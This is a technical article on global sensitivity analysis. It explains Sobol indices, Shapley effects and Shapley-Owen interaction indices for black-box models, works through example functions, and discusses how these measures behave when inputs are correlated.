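# Shapley effects and Sobol indices as measures of which inputs drive a black-box model

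## Output variance and Sobol indices

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs. The model can be a climate simulation, a structural engineering code or a machine-learning system, as long as an analyst can supply d input values and get back one number, f(X1, …, Xd). A model is a black box if the analyst can run it but its inner workings are hidden or too complicated to read. Sobol indices and Shapley effects measure how much of the variation in such a model's output comes from each input.

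Ilya Sobol′ published his indices in 1990, and an English version followed in 1993. In 2014, Art Owen proposed splitting output variance using the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for sharing a team's earnings among its members. Song and colleagues named the resulting shares "Shapley effects" in 2016. Owen and Prieur (2016) recount this history in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*.

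Both measures are global, meaning that they concern the model's behaviour over the whole range of its inputs and not its answer in one particular case. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, contrasts this with local sensitivity, the partial derivative of the output at one chosen point. A small function, which will also serve in later sections, makes the difference concrete:

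f = 2X1 + X2 + X2X3 + X1X2X3

When all three inputs are zero, the derivative of f with respect to X3 is zero, so X3 would appear unimportant in a local analysis there. At X1 = X2 = 1, the derivative is 2. Both values are correct, but neither describes the role of X3 in general.

### Explained variance

An output has a variance only if its inputs have probabilities. The analyst therefore assumes a joint probability distribution for the inputs, called the input distribution. It might represent measurement error or the frequencies in a dataset, and Owen and Prieur stress that the user chooses it. Inputs that are not random, such as the dimensions of a part that an engineer has yet to settle, also need a distribution. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), they are usually treated as uniform over the design space. For the example function f, let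 X1, X2 and X3 be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The indices below don't depend on any other feature of these distributions, because no input appears in f to a power above one.

Suppose now that someone learns the values of the inputs in a set A, written X_A, and remains uncertain about the rest. The best guess at the output, in the sense of least squared error, is the conditional expectation E[f(X) | X_A], which is the average output over everything still unknown. If A contains only X1, the guess is 2X1, since the other three terms average to zero. The guess changes with the values learned, and the more it moves, the more those inputs matter. Its variance is the explained variance:

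c(A) = Var(E[f(X) | X_A])

The law of total variance relates c(A) to what stays uncertain:

Var f(X) = Var(E[f(X) | X_A]) + E[Var(f(X) | X_A)]

The last term is the variance that remains after learning X_A, averaged over the values of X_A, and it equals the mean squared error of the best prediction from X_A. In *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, Cho and Joseph (2026) therefore interpret c(A) as the reduction in prediction error from using the inputs in A instead of the overall mean. With no inputs known, c(∅) = 0. Learning another input never lowers c, which equals the full output variance when all inputs are known. Changing an input's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change c(A) because the input carries the same information.

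The example function has variance 7. Learning X1 reduces this by 4 on average, leaving 3, but the remaining variance depends on the value of X1. If X1 = 2, the function becomes 4 + X2 + 3X2X3, whose variance is 1 + 9 = 10, more than the original 7. If X1 = −1, the interaction terms cancel and the variance drops to 1.

### Variance components

When the inputs are independent, the functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, splits the output variance into parts attributed to single inputs and parts attributed to groups of inputs. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, traces the technique to Fisher and Mackenzie, who in 1923 partitioned the variance of a quantity among sets of experimental factors, and to Hoeffding, who extended the idea to general functions in 1948. Sobol′ reached the same decomposition by a different method in 1969.

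The construction goes from small sets to large ones. Start with the overall mean, f_∅ = E[f(X)]. For each single input j, take the best guess from that input and subtract the mean:

f_{j} = E[f(X) | X_j] − f_∅

For each pair, take the best guess from the pair and subtract the mean and both single-input effects. In general, the effect of a set A is whatever the best guess from A contains that no smaller set inside A has already supplied:

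f_A = E[f(X) | X_A] − (the sum of f_B over all B strictly inside A)

Adding up all the effects returns f exactly. The reason for this particular subtraction is that every effect f_A then averages to zero over any one of its own inputs, with the others held still. Take two different sets A and B. Some input j belongs to one of them and not to the other, say to A. Average the product f_A · f_B over X_j first. Independence means that fixing the other inputs does not alter the distribution of X_j, so f_A averages to zero while f_B does not move, and the product vanishes. The effects are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances:

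Var f(X) = the sum of V_A over all non-empty sets A, where V_A = Var(f_A)

V_A is the variance component of A. If A contains one input, V_A is the variance due to that input alone. If A contains two or more, V_A is the variance due to their interaction, which is the part of their joint influence that is not a sum of the influences of smaller sets. The argument needs independence at the step where X_j keeps its distribution, so it fails when inputs are correlated, though c(A) remains well defined.

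Explained variance and components carry the same information. The best guess from A is the sum of all effects inside A, so c(A) is the sum of the components V_B over all sets B contained in A. Going the other way takes alternating addition and subtraction. For two inputs,

V_{2,3} = c({2,3}) − c({2}) − c({3})

and for three,

V_{1,2,3} = c({1,2,3}) − c({1,2}) − c({1,3}) − c({2,3}) + c({1}) + c({2}) + c({3})

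In the example, the construction recovers the four terms of the formula, because each term already averages to zero over each of its inputs.

| Set A | Best guess from A | c(A) | Component V_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2X1 | 4 | 4 |
| {2} | X2 | 1 | 1 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 2X1 + X2 | 5 | 0 |
| {1,3} | 2X1 | 4 | 0 |
| {2,3} | X2 + X2X3 | 2 | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | f | 7 | 1 |

The triple interaction is correct, since 7 − 5 − 4 − 2 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 1. The non-zero components are 4, 1, 1 and 1.

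### First-order and total indices

A model with d inputs has 2^d − 1 variance components, which is 7 for three inputs and 1,023 for ten. A thousand numbers are hard to interpret, so analysts usually report two per input.

The first-order Sobol index of input j is the share of output variance that the input explains on its own:

S_j = c({j}) / Var f = V_{j} / Var f

In plain English, as *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) has it, S_j is the fraction by which the output variance would fall, on average, if one could fix X_j. The total Sobol index, which Homma and Saltelli introduced in 1996, is the share left unexplained by all the other inputs together:

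T_j = 1 − c(all inputs except j) / Var f

With independent inputs, the total index T_j is the sum of every variance component whose set includes j, divided by Var f. By the law of total variance, it is also the fraction of Var f that remains, on average, once every input except X_j is known. In the example, the terms containing X3 are X2X3 and X1X2X3, which each have variance 1, so T_3 = 2/7.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
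|---|---|---|
| X1 | 4/7 | 5/7 |
| X2 | 1/7 | 3/7 |
| X3 | 0 | 2/7 |
| Sum | 5/7 | 10/7 |

The two indices suit different decisions. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) goes through a standard list of these decisions. In factor prioritization, the analyst can reduce the uncertainty of one input, perhaps by paying for a better measurement, and wants the greatest expected drop in output variance. The analyst should choose the input with the largest first-order index, here X1, which is expected to reduce the variance from 7 to 3. This drop is an average over the possible values of X1, and the actual change can differ, as the case X1 = 2 showed.

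In factor fixing, the analyst simplifies the model by permanently setting an input to a constant. The total index is a better guide than the first-order index to which inputs can be fixed. In the example, X3 has a first-order index of exactly zero, because knowing X3 alone does not change the expected output, yet it appears in two of the four terms. Sobol′ proved a bound relating the total index to the error of the simplified model, measured as its mean squared difference from f divided by Var f. For any constant, the error is at least the total index of the fixed input. If the analyst draws the constant at random from the input's distribution, the error is less than three times the total index with probability above one half. An input with a total index of zero can be fixed without loss. In the example, fixing X3 at a value z gives an error of (2/7)(1 + z²), which equals the lower bound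 at z = 0 and is twice the bound at z = 1.

Iooss and Prieur also list variance cutting, where the analyst must reduce the output variance to a target by fixing as few inputs as possible. This requires c(A) for sets of inputs. In the example, learning X1 and X2 is enough to reduce the expected variance to 2, since c({1,2}) = 5. Learning X2 and X3 would leave it at 5.

All of these answers depend on the input distribution as much as on the formula, so a reported Sobol index is incomplete without that distribution. Halving the standard deviation of X1 while keeping f fixed changes the components to 1, 1, 1 and 1/4. X1 and X2 then tie on the first-order index, but X2 has a much larger total index, 9/13 against 5/13. Changing a mean can also turn part of an interaction into a separate influence. If X3 has mean 1 instead of 0, the term X2X3 contributes an additional X2 term, and the variance due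 to X2 alone rises from 1 to 4.

### Getting the indices from model runs

The indices can be estimated without a formula for f. Suppose we draw a point X from the input distribution, then a second point that keeps the values in A and takes fresh independent values for all other inputs. Given X_A, the two outputs are independent and have the same expected value, so their covariance across draws is the variance of that expected value, which is c(A). Averaging over N such pairs estimates c(A) without computing any effect f_A. Sobol′ regarded estimating the indices directly from model runs as the main breakthrough of his early work, more so than the indices themselves. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) describes a widely used design that shares runs between inputs and estimates all first-order and total indices with N(d + 2) runs.

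For the example, N = 10,000 means 50,000 evaluations, which is easy for a formula but impractical for a simulation that takes an hour per run. Vannucci is concerned with a different obstacle, which arises when the data are a fixed table of past cases, such as a hospital registry, and nobody can rerun a patient with one input changed. In both situations, analysts fit a surrogate, a model trained on the available input-output data that is quick to evaluate at any point, and compute the indices from it. Errors in the surrogate therefore lead to errors in the indices.

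### Why neither index divides the variance

People often want to read importance measures as percentages of a whole, and Sobol indices resist this. First-order indices leave out interactions, so with independent inputs they sum to at most 1. They reach 1 only when f is additive, a sum of functions of one input each. Total indices include each interaction once for every input in it. Cho and Joseph write the sum as

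T_1 + … + T_d = (the sum of |A| · V_A over all sets A) / Var f

where |A| is the number of inputs in A. The sum is at least 1, and Owen calls it the mean dimension of the function: the average size of the sets that carry the variance. In the example it is (4 + 1 + 2 + 3)/7 = 10/7. The triple interaction has a variance of 1, and it enters the totals of X1, X2 and X3 in full, which makes 3.

How much this matters depends on the model. Sobol′ tested a product of eight factors, each a function of a different input distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Two of the factors range from 0 to 2, and the other six only from 0.75 to 1.25. The first-order indices are 0.329 for each of the two strong inputs and 0.021 for each of the weak ones, and they sum to about 0.78. The total indices, calculated from the same formula, are about 0.50 and 0.04 and sum to about 1.24. Both indices rank the inputs in the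 same order, so an analyst who only wanted a ranking could use either.

Sobol′ described a case where first-order indices would miss most of the variance. Two inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements, and the output depends mainly on compounds that contain both. Each first-order index may then be tiny while the interaction is large. Total indices would count the full interaction for each element. To get shares that sum to the whole, we have to split the interaction between the two elements, and Shapley's rule gives half to each.

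## How Shapley effects divide the variance

Shapley devised his 1953 rule to divide a team's total earnings among its members. It assumes we know what every possible team of those members could earn. Owen (2016), in *Sobol’ Indices*, gives an example with three members, A, B and C, who would each earn 4 million Swiss francs alone. A and B together would earn 9 million, A and C 10 million, B and C 11 million, and all three 15 million.

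Shapley's rule adds the members one at a time and credits each with the rise in earnings when they join. In the order A, B, C, the credits are 4 million for A, 5 million for B and 6 million for C. In the order C, B, A, they are 4 million for C, 7 million for B and 4 million for A. Averaging over all six orders gives A 4.5 million, B 5 million and C 5.5 million. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", where a coalition is a team.

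In Art Owen's 2014 proposal the inputs are the players, and the worth of a team A is its explained variance c(A). The full team is worth Var f, so the rule divides the whole output variance. The Shapley effect of input j is its average gain in explained variance, as a share of the total:

Sh_j = (1 / Var f) × the average, over all d! orders, of [c(P ∪ {j}) − c(P)]

P is the set of inputs that join before j. Some papers, including Owen and Prieur's, do not divide by Var f. No effect can be negative, because learning another input never lowers c.

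For the example function f = 2X1 + X2 + X2X3 + X1X2X3, the gains are as follows.

| Order of joining | Gain of X1 | Gain of X2 | Gain of X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 13/3 | 11/6 | 5/6 |

Each row sums to 7, the variance of f, and so do the averages. Dividing the averages by 7 gives Shapley effects of about 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12.

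An input's gain depends on which inputs joined before it but not on the sequence in which they did so. X3 gains 2 in both of the orders where it comes last. We can therefore group the orders by the set A that precedes j. There are |A|! ways to arrange the inputs in A and (d − |A| − 1)! ways to arrange those that come after j, which leads to the formula by subsets:

Sh_j = (1 / Var f) × the sum, over all sets A without j, of [|A|! (d − |A| − 1)! / d!] × [c(A ∪ {j}) − c(A)]

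X3 can be added to the empty set, {1}, {2} or {1,2}. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the gains are 0, 0, 1 and 2. The weighted sum is 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6, as in the table. The weights on the subsets of each size sum to 1/d, however many subsets of that size there are. The Banzhaf value, a related rule, weights all subsets equally, and its shares need not sum to the total variance.

### The four axioms

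Averaging over orders is one of many ways to share a total. The usual defence of Shapley's method is that it alone satisfies four axioms.

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the worth of the full team. The Shapley effects therefore sum to 1, with no variance left over or counted twice.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every team containing neither of them get equal shares. Two inputs with the same gains in explained variance have the same effect.
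- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any team gets nothing. With independent inputs, this covers any input on which f does not depend. With correlated inputs, an inactive input can still add explained variance by carrying information about an active one.
- Additivity: if each team's worth is the sum of two amounts, a player's share is the sum of that player's shares of the two amounts.

All four axioms are needed. Without the dummy axiom, for instance, we could give each input an equal share of the variance, Var f / d, and still satisfy the other three.

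Additivity is the most disputable axiom because its meaning for variance is the least clear. It applies to sums of worths, not sums of models. If one model is X1 and another is −X1, their sum is zero and has no variance, but their explained variances add up to 2 Var X1. An input's effects in two models therefore don't determine its effect in their sum.

The additivity axiom does apply when c itself splits into a sum or an average. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) uses the fact that the explained variance c(A) is the average, over input points, of the squared distance between the best guess from A and the overall mean. By additivity, we can compute a Shapley value at each point and average these values to get the overall Shapley effect. The paper does this for a neural network fitted to the medical insurance premiums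 of 986 people. Age had by far the largest values for people under 30, while organ transplants and chronic diseases mattered most between 30 and 40, a pattern that the single effect of age averages over.

Without additivity, the other three properties (efficiency, symmetry and dummy) would also allow a rule that splits each interaction in proportion to its members' first-order indices, or equally if these are all zero. In the example, the interaction of X2 and X3 would go entirely to X2, and the triple interaction would go 4/5 to X1 and 1/5 to X2. The shares would be 4.8, 2.2 and 0 out of 7. Some analysts might prefer this rule because it gives most of a joint influence to the inputs that matter most on their own.

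*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) excludes such rules with a condition that does not mention sums of games. The condition, called strong monotonicity, is that if a player's gains on joining each team stay the same or rise, the player's share must not fall. Young proved that Shapley's is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies it. The proportional rule does not, because changing the term 2X1 to 3X1 leaves X2's gains unchanged but reduces X2's part of the triple interaction from 1/5 to 1/10.

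In *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit*, Huettner and Sunder (2012) recommend Young's conditions for dividing the R² of a regression, the fraction of variance it explains. They point out that monotonicity is reasonable only for the amounts of variance, before they are divided by the total. With 3X1 in the formula, the variance credited to X2 stays at 11/6, but its percentage falls from 26% to 15% because the total grows from 7 to 12.

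Balanced contributions can also replace additivity, along with symmetry and dummy. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, describe it as the principle that any two players gain equally from each other's presence. In the example, the variance credited to X3 would fall from 5/6 to 0 if X2 were never available, and X2's would fall from 11/6 to 1 if X3 were never available, a loss of 5/6 in both cases. Basteck and Huettner (2023) instead derive the Shapley value from the requirement that no group of players can profit by manipulating the worths. That is a good reason to choose a rule that governs people, but it carries less weight here because inputs can't manipulate the worths.

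Since monotonicity and balanced contributions can each replace additivity, a critic of Shapley's rule has to reject all three. Fryer and colleagues make a more basic objection: the axioms single out one rule only after someone has chosen the worth function, and they don't show that the resulting shares suit a particular task. Explained variance is one such choice. An analyst interested in failures might replace the output with an indicator that equals 1 when the simulated system fails and 0 otherwise, as Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) do in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*. The axioms still hold, but the effects can be quite different.

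### Another worth with the same effects

There is a second natural way to measure a team's worth by variance. Instead of asking how much variance the inputs in A explain, we can ask how much remains, on average, when every input outside A is known:

E[Var(f(X) | X_−A)] = Var f − c(all inputs outside A)

For a single input, c({j}) is the numerator of the first-order Sobol index, and this alternative is the numerator of the total index. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016) proved in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* that the two worths give the same Shapley effects, even when the inputs are correlated.

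The reason is that the alternative worth reverses the orders. Suppose j joins after the inputs in P. The alternative worth then rises by

c(all inputs outside P) − c(all inputs outside P except j)

This is j's gain in ordinary explained variance in the reversed order, where it joins the inputs that originally came after it. For example, X3 gains nothing under the alternative worth when it joins last in the order X1, X2, X3, or under c when it joins first in the order X3, X2, X1. Reversing all d! orders gives the same set of orders, so the two averages are equal.

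### Equal shares of each variance component

With independent inputs, there is a much simpler formula for the effects. The explained variance c(A) is then the sum of the variance components V_B over all sets B inside A. As the inputs join one by one, V_B enters the total at the moment when the last member of B arrives, and that member gets all of it. Each member of B is equally likely to be the last of them in a random order, so each receives V_B / |B| on average. Hence

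Sh_j = (1 / Var f) × the sum, over all sets B containing j, of V_B / |B|

Owen proved this in 2014. In the example, X1 gets its own component and a third of the triple interaction, for a total of 4 + 1/3 = 13/3. X2 gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6, and X3 gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

The axioms lead to the same formula. If the effect function f_B is treated as a model on its own, its explained variance is V_B for any team that includes all of B and zero for every other team. Inputs outside B are dummies and get nothing. The members of B are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them V_B / |B|. Summing these worth functions over all sets B gives c, so additivity gives the formula. Every worth function in this argument is the explained variance of some model, so the axioms determine the formula even if they are required to hold only for explained variances.

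The formula also implies that S_j ≤ Sh_j ≤ T_j, so the Shapley effect lies between the two Sobol indices. All three include V_{j} in full. The first-order index includes none of the interactions that involve j, the total index includes all of them, and the Shapley effect includes a fraction 1/|B| of each. This ordering can fail when the inputs are correlated, because the components can then be negative.

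### The midpoint as a shortcut

The midpoint between the two Sobol indices, (S_j + T_j)/2, counts half of each interaction that involves j. Half is the correct share for an interaction between two inputs, but too much for a larger one. Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo (2020), in *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis*, conclude that with independent inputs the Shapley effect is never greater than the midpoint, and that the two are equal if j takes part in no interaction of order above two. The example has a triple interaction, so the midpoints are too high.

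| Input | First-order index | Shapley effect | Midpoint | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.571 | 0.619 | 0.643 | 0.714 |
| X2 | 0.143 | 0.262 | 0.286 | 0.429 |
| X3 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| Sum | 0.714 | 1 | 1.071 | 1.429 |

Each midpoint is too high by 1/42, or about 0.024, because it includes half of the triple interaction instead of a third. The midpoints sum to 7.5/7.

The shortcut is useful because an analyst can estimate all the first-order and total indices from far fewer model runs than it takes to find c for every subset. The analyst can also bound its error. The true effects sum to 1 and no midpoint is below its effect, so no midpoint can be wrong by more than the amount by which the midpoints' sum exceeds 1. For Sobol′'s product of eight factors, the midpoints are 0.41 for each strong input and 0.03 for each weak one, and they sum to about 1.01. Each is within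 about 0.01 of the true Shapley effect, even though the function contains interactions of every order up to eight. In practice the Sobol indices are estimates, and the bound doesn't account for their errors.

### What the effects add and what they hide

If the inputs are independent and f is additive, each input's first-order index, Shapley effect and total index are equal. Plischke and colleagues conclude that Shapley effects are worth computing only if the first-order and total indices differ greatly or the inputs are dependent.

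The Ishigami function, a standard test case, has such a gap:

f = sin(X1) · (1 + X3⁴/10) + 7 sin²(X2)

The three inputs are independent and uniform between −π and π. X1 interacts with X3, and X2 interacts with neither. X2 has the larger first-order index, 0.44 against 0.31 for X1, but X1 has the larger total index, 0.56 against 0.44. The Shapley effects are 0.436 for X1, 0.442 for X2 and 0.122 for X3. They give a single ranking and a set of percentages, which neither Sobol index does. But X2 ranks above X1 only because the Shapley effects split the interaction between X1 and X3 equally. If X1 received 55% of it instead of 50%, X1 would rank first.

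A single number per input also can't show whether the input acts alone or jointly. Let X1 and X2 be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and compare X1 + X2 with √2 · X1X2. Both functions have variance 2, and each input has a Shapley effect of 1/2 in both. Learning X1 removes half of the sum's variance but, on average, none of the product's, because the product's mean is 0 whatever the value of X1.

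This matters for the decisions that analysts make with sensitivity indices. Suppose there are five such inputs and the function is

f = X1 · (X2 + X3 + X4) + 1.2 · X5

X1 has the largest Shapley effect, 1.5 out of a variance of 4.44, with X5 close behind at 1.44. Someone who can measure only one input should choose X5, since measuring X1 alone is not expected to reduce the variance. This choice should therefore be based on the first-order index rather than the Shapley effect.

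An input with a small Shapley effect may still be unsafe to fix at a constant. If ten inputs matter only through a single ten-way interaction, each has a Shapley effect of 0.1 but a total index of 1, so fixing any one of them would ruin the model. With d inputs, the total index can be as much as d times the Shapley effect. If the inputs are independent, one with a Shapley effect of exactly zero is safe to fix, because its total index is also zero. Monteiro and colleagues list another limitation, that Shapley effects can't separate interaction between inputs from dependence between them.

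### Shapley-Owen interaction indices

Rabitti and Borgonovo (2019), in *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, proposed to fill this gap with a Shapley-type index for groups of inputs. The Owen in the name is the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who defined the index for pairs of players in 1972, and not Art Owen. For a pair of inputs i and j, the starting point is the extra explained variance from learning both, beyond what each would add separately, when the inputs in A are already known:

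c(A ∪ {i,j}) − c(A ∪ {i}) − c(A ∪ {j}) + c(A)

The index is a weighted average of this quantity over all sets A that contain neither i nor j. The weights are |A|! (d − |A| − 2)! / (d − 1)!, and we again divide by Var f to get a proportion. For X2 and X3 in the example, A is either empty or {1}, each with weight 1/2. The extra explained variance is 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the first case and 7 − 5 − 4 + 4 = 2 in the second. Their average is 3/2, so the index is 3/14. The other two pairs each have an index of 1/14, which comes entirely from the triple interaction.

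The index is also the difference between two Shapley values, divided by Var f. The variance credited to X3 is 3/2 if the analyst knows X2 from the start and 0 if X2 is never available, so the interaction index of X2 and X3 is 3/2 before dividing by Var f. In the earlier comparison, the index is 0 for X1 + X2 and 1 for √2 · X1X2, so it distinguishes two functions that have identical Shapley effects.

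With independent inputs, the interaction index of a group is a weighted sum of the variance components of all sets that contain the group, divided by Var f. A set with k more members than the group has weight 1/(k + 1). The index is therefore never negative, and it is at least the group's own variance component divided by Var f. In the Ishigami function, only X1 and X3 have a non-zero interaction index. It is 0.244, twice the Shapley effect of X3, which acts only through that interaction.

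These interaction indices are best used beside the Shapley effects, to indicate which inputs need to be considered together. They are not shares of the variance, because the axioms that determine them include linearity, dummy and symmetry but not efficiency. Adding them to the Shapley effects would count interactions more than once. Ten inputs give 45 pairs to examine.

When inputs are correlated, the index can also be negative, which Borgonovo and colleagues call an antagonistic interaction. Suppose f = X1 and X2 is an exact copy of X1. Each input alone explains all of the variance, so learning both explains no more than learning one. The index for the pair is (1 − 1 − 1 + 0) / 1 = −1, which is negative because the two inputs are redundant.

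## Sobol indices and Shapley effects when inputs are correlated

Owen and Prieur point out that the variables in observational data are almost never independent, and that engineers often restrict a design to certain combinations of dimensions for safety or cost. First-order indices, total indices and Shapley effects are still defined then, because they depend only on the explained variance c(A), but the split into variance components no longer holds.

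If f = X1 + X2, where both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, the output variance is 2 + 2r. Given X1, the expected value of X2 is rX1, so the expected output is (1 + r)X1. The variance of this is c({1}) = (1 + r)², and c({2}) is the same by symmetry.

Suppose we run the ANOVA construction anyway. The single-input effects are (1 + r)X1 and (1 + r)X2. Their sum is (1 + r)f, so the pair gets the correction −r(X1 + X2), although f contains no interaction. At r = 0.9 the variances of the three effects are 3.61, 3.61 and 3.08, which sum to 10.3, while the variance of f is 3.8. The difference comes from the covariances between the effects, which are no longer orthogonal (uncorrelated with each other).

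The subtraction formula also fails, giving V_{1,2} = 3.8 − 3.61 − 3.61 = −3.42, which can't be a variance. The negative value measures redundancy. Either input can explain the same 3.42 of the variance, and each explains only 0.19 that the other can't. When the correlation is negative, V_{1,2} is positive. At r = −0.5, the output variance is 1, each input explains 0.25 by itself, and V_{1,2} is 0.5. The two inputs partly cancel, so you learn little about the sum from knowing one of them.

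### The order of the indices reverses

Dividing by the output variance gives each input a first-order index of (1 + r)/2, a total index of (1 − r)/2 and a Shapley effect of 1/2.

| Correlation r | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

When inputs are independent, the first-order index is never larger than the Shapley effect, and the Shapley effect is never larger than the total index. A positive correlation reverses this order because it makes V_{1,2} negative. The Shapley effect still includes half of V_{1,2} and the total index all of it, since these identities hold under any dependence.

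Correlation can also push the sum of the first-order indices above 1 and the sum of the total indices below 1. At r = 0.9, the sums are 1.9 and 0.1. Song and colleagues showed with numerical examples that the two indices can mislead under dependence even when used together. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque, 2018) gives the example of a model that adds three Gaussian inputs with standard deviations 0.2, 0.6 and 1 and all correlations equal to 0.5. The first-order indices sum to 1.90 and the total indices to 0.40, while the Shapley effects are 0.17, 0.31 and 0.52, which sum to 1.

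*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) represents the variance explained by two inputs to a linear model as overlapping circles. One kind of index counts the overlap twice, another leaves it out, and Shapley effects split it equally between the inputs.

Correlation and interaction can also offset each other. For the product X1X2 of the same two Gaussian inputs, Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque's formulas give a first-order index of 2r²/(1 + r²) and a total index of (1 − r²)/(1 + r²). At r ≈ 0.58 both equal 1/2, and so does the Shapley effect. The sum of two independent inputs with equal variance gives the same values. When inputs are correlated, equal first-order and total indices are therefore no longer evidence that a model is additive.

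When inputs are correlated, a small total index also no longer shows that an input can be fixed at a constant with little error. At r = 0.9 each input in the sum has a total index of 0.05, but this is the share of variance lost when one input is dropped and predicted from the other, and dropping both loses all the variance. Holding X1 at a constant z while X2 varies as before gives a relative error of (1 + z²)/3.8, which is at least 0.26 for any z. If the inputs were independent, Sobol′'s result for a total index of 0.05 would make an error below 0.15 more likely than not for a randomly drawn constant.

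### A decomposition for dependent inputs

One response is to adapt the decomposition to correlated inputs. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, extend earlier work by Charles Stone and Giles Hooker. They require only that the effect of a set of inputs be uncorrelated with the effects of smaller sets inside it, so the effects of {1} and {2} may be correlated. For f = X1 + X2, the effects of {1} and {2} are then X1 and X2, and the effect of the pair is zero.

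The output variance now includes covariances between effects. Chastaing and colleagues assign them with this index:

S_A = [Var(f_A) + the sum of Cov(f_A, f_B)] / Var f

The sum runs over the sets B that neither contain A nor lie inside it. These indices sum to 1 and reduce to the ordinary components divided by Var f when the inputs are independent. In the example, each input gets (1 + r)/(2 + 2r) = 1/2. At r = 0.9, the input's own variance contributes 0.26 of this and the covariance contributes 0.24. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) recommends reading the two parts separately, but notes that the conclusions can depend on how the index is split.

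One of Owen and Prieur's two objections is that the decomposition needs a strong condition on the input distribution. For every way of dividing the inputs into two groups, the joint density must be at least some fixed positive fraction of the product of the two groups' densities. This rules out distributions with holes, where some values of the two groups occur separately but never together. For example, a uniform distribution on the triangle where X1 ≤ X2 fails because X1 can be 0.9 and X2 can be 0.1, but not at the same time. Correlated Gaussian inputs also fail, even though they have no holes. If the correlation is positive, the joint density becomes vanishingly small relative to the product when one input is very high and the other very low.

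Later work has largely answered this objection. In *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) prove that a unique decomposition exists under two milder conditions. Roughly, no group of inputs may exactly determine another, and the dependence between groups must not be degenerate. Two Gaussian inputs meet both conditions if their correlation is strictly between −1 and 1. The effects can still be correlated, so the variance decomposition still includes covariance terms.

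Owen and Prieur also object that the resulting importance can be negative. Suppose X1 is −1 or 1 and X2 is −3 or 3, with each value equally likely, and their signs are opposite three quarters of the time. Every combination occurs, so the density condition holds. The variances are 1 and 9 and the covariance is −1.5, so f = X1 + X2 has variance 7. The generalised index is (1 − 1.5)/7 = −0.07 for X1 and 1.07 for X2. An input that f ignores would get zero and rank above X1. Hart (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, concludes that such indices do not measure importance quantitatively.

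The negative sign is informative, though, because X1 tends to offset X2 and so reduces the variance of the output. If we shrink the values of X1 to −0.9 and 0.9 and keep the correlation, the variance of f rises from 7 to 7.11. The Shapley effects, 0.07 and 0.93, are sensible shares but don't show this.

Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque tested a sum of three inputs, X1, X2 and X3, with standard deviations 0.2, 0.6 and 1. X1 had a correlation of 0.75 with each of the other two, which had a correlation of 0.15 with each other. X1 had the largest first-order Sobol index, 0.95, and the largest Shapley effect, 0.46. But when they cut the standard deviations by 20%, one at a time, the output variance fell least for X1, from 2.06 to 1.95, compared with 1.86 for X2 and 1.60 for X3. They conclude that neither the Sobol indices nor the Shapley effects identify the input whose uncertainty an analyst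 should reduce.

That conclusion depends on what "reduce" means. Learning the value of X1 would remove 95% of the variance, because X1 carries information about both of the other inputs, but narrowing the spread of X1 would not narrow theirs. The first-order index is still the right guide for deciding what to measure, but in this linear model the covariance-based indices are better for deciding which input to control more tightly. They are 0.14, 0.26 and 0.60, the same ranking as in the test.

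### Linear functions of Gaussian inputs

Shapley effects avoid both of Owen and Prieur's objections. Even when inputs are dependent, the gains in each ordering of the inputs add up to Var f, and learning another input never lowers c.

Owen and Prieur derived an explicit formula for a linear function f = β1X1 + … + βdXd of jointly Gaussian inputs. When the analyst already knows the inputs in A, the gain from learning X_j is

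Cov(X_j, f | X_A)² / Var(X_j | X_A)

The Shapley effect averages these gains as usual. The covariance and variance in the formula are conditional on X_A. For Gaussian inputs they do not depend on the value of X_A, which makes an exact formula possible. The formula requires that no input be an exact linear combination of the others, because some denominators would then be zero. In the example f = X1 + X2, the gain from X1 is (1 + r)² when it is added first and 1 − r² when it is added second, so its Shapley effect is 1 + r, half of the output variance.

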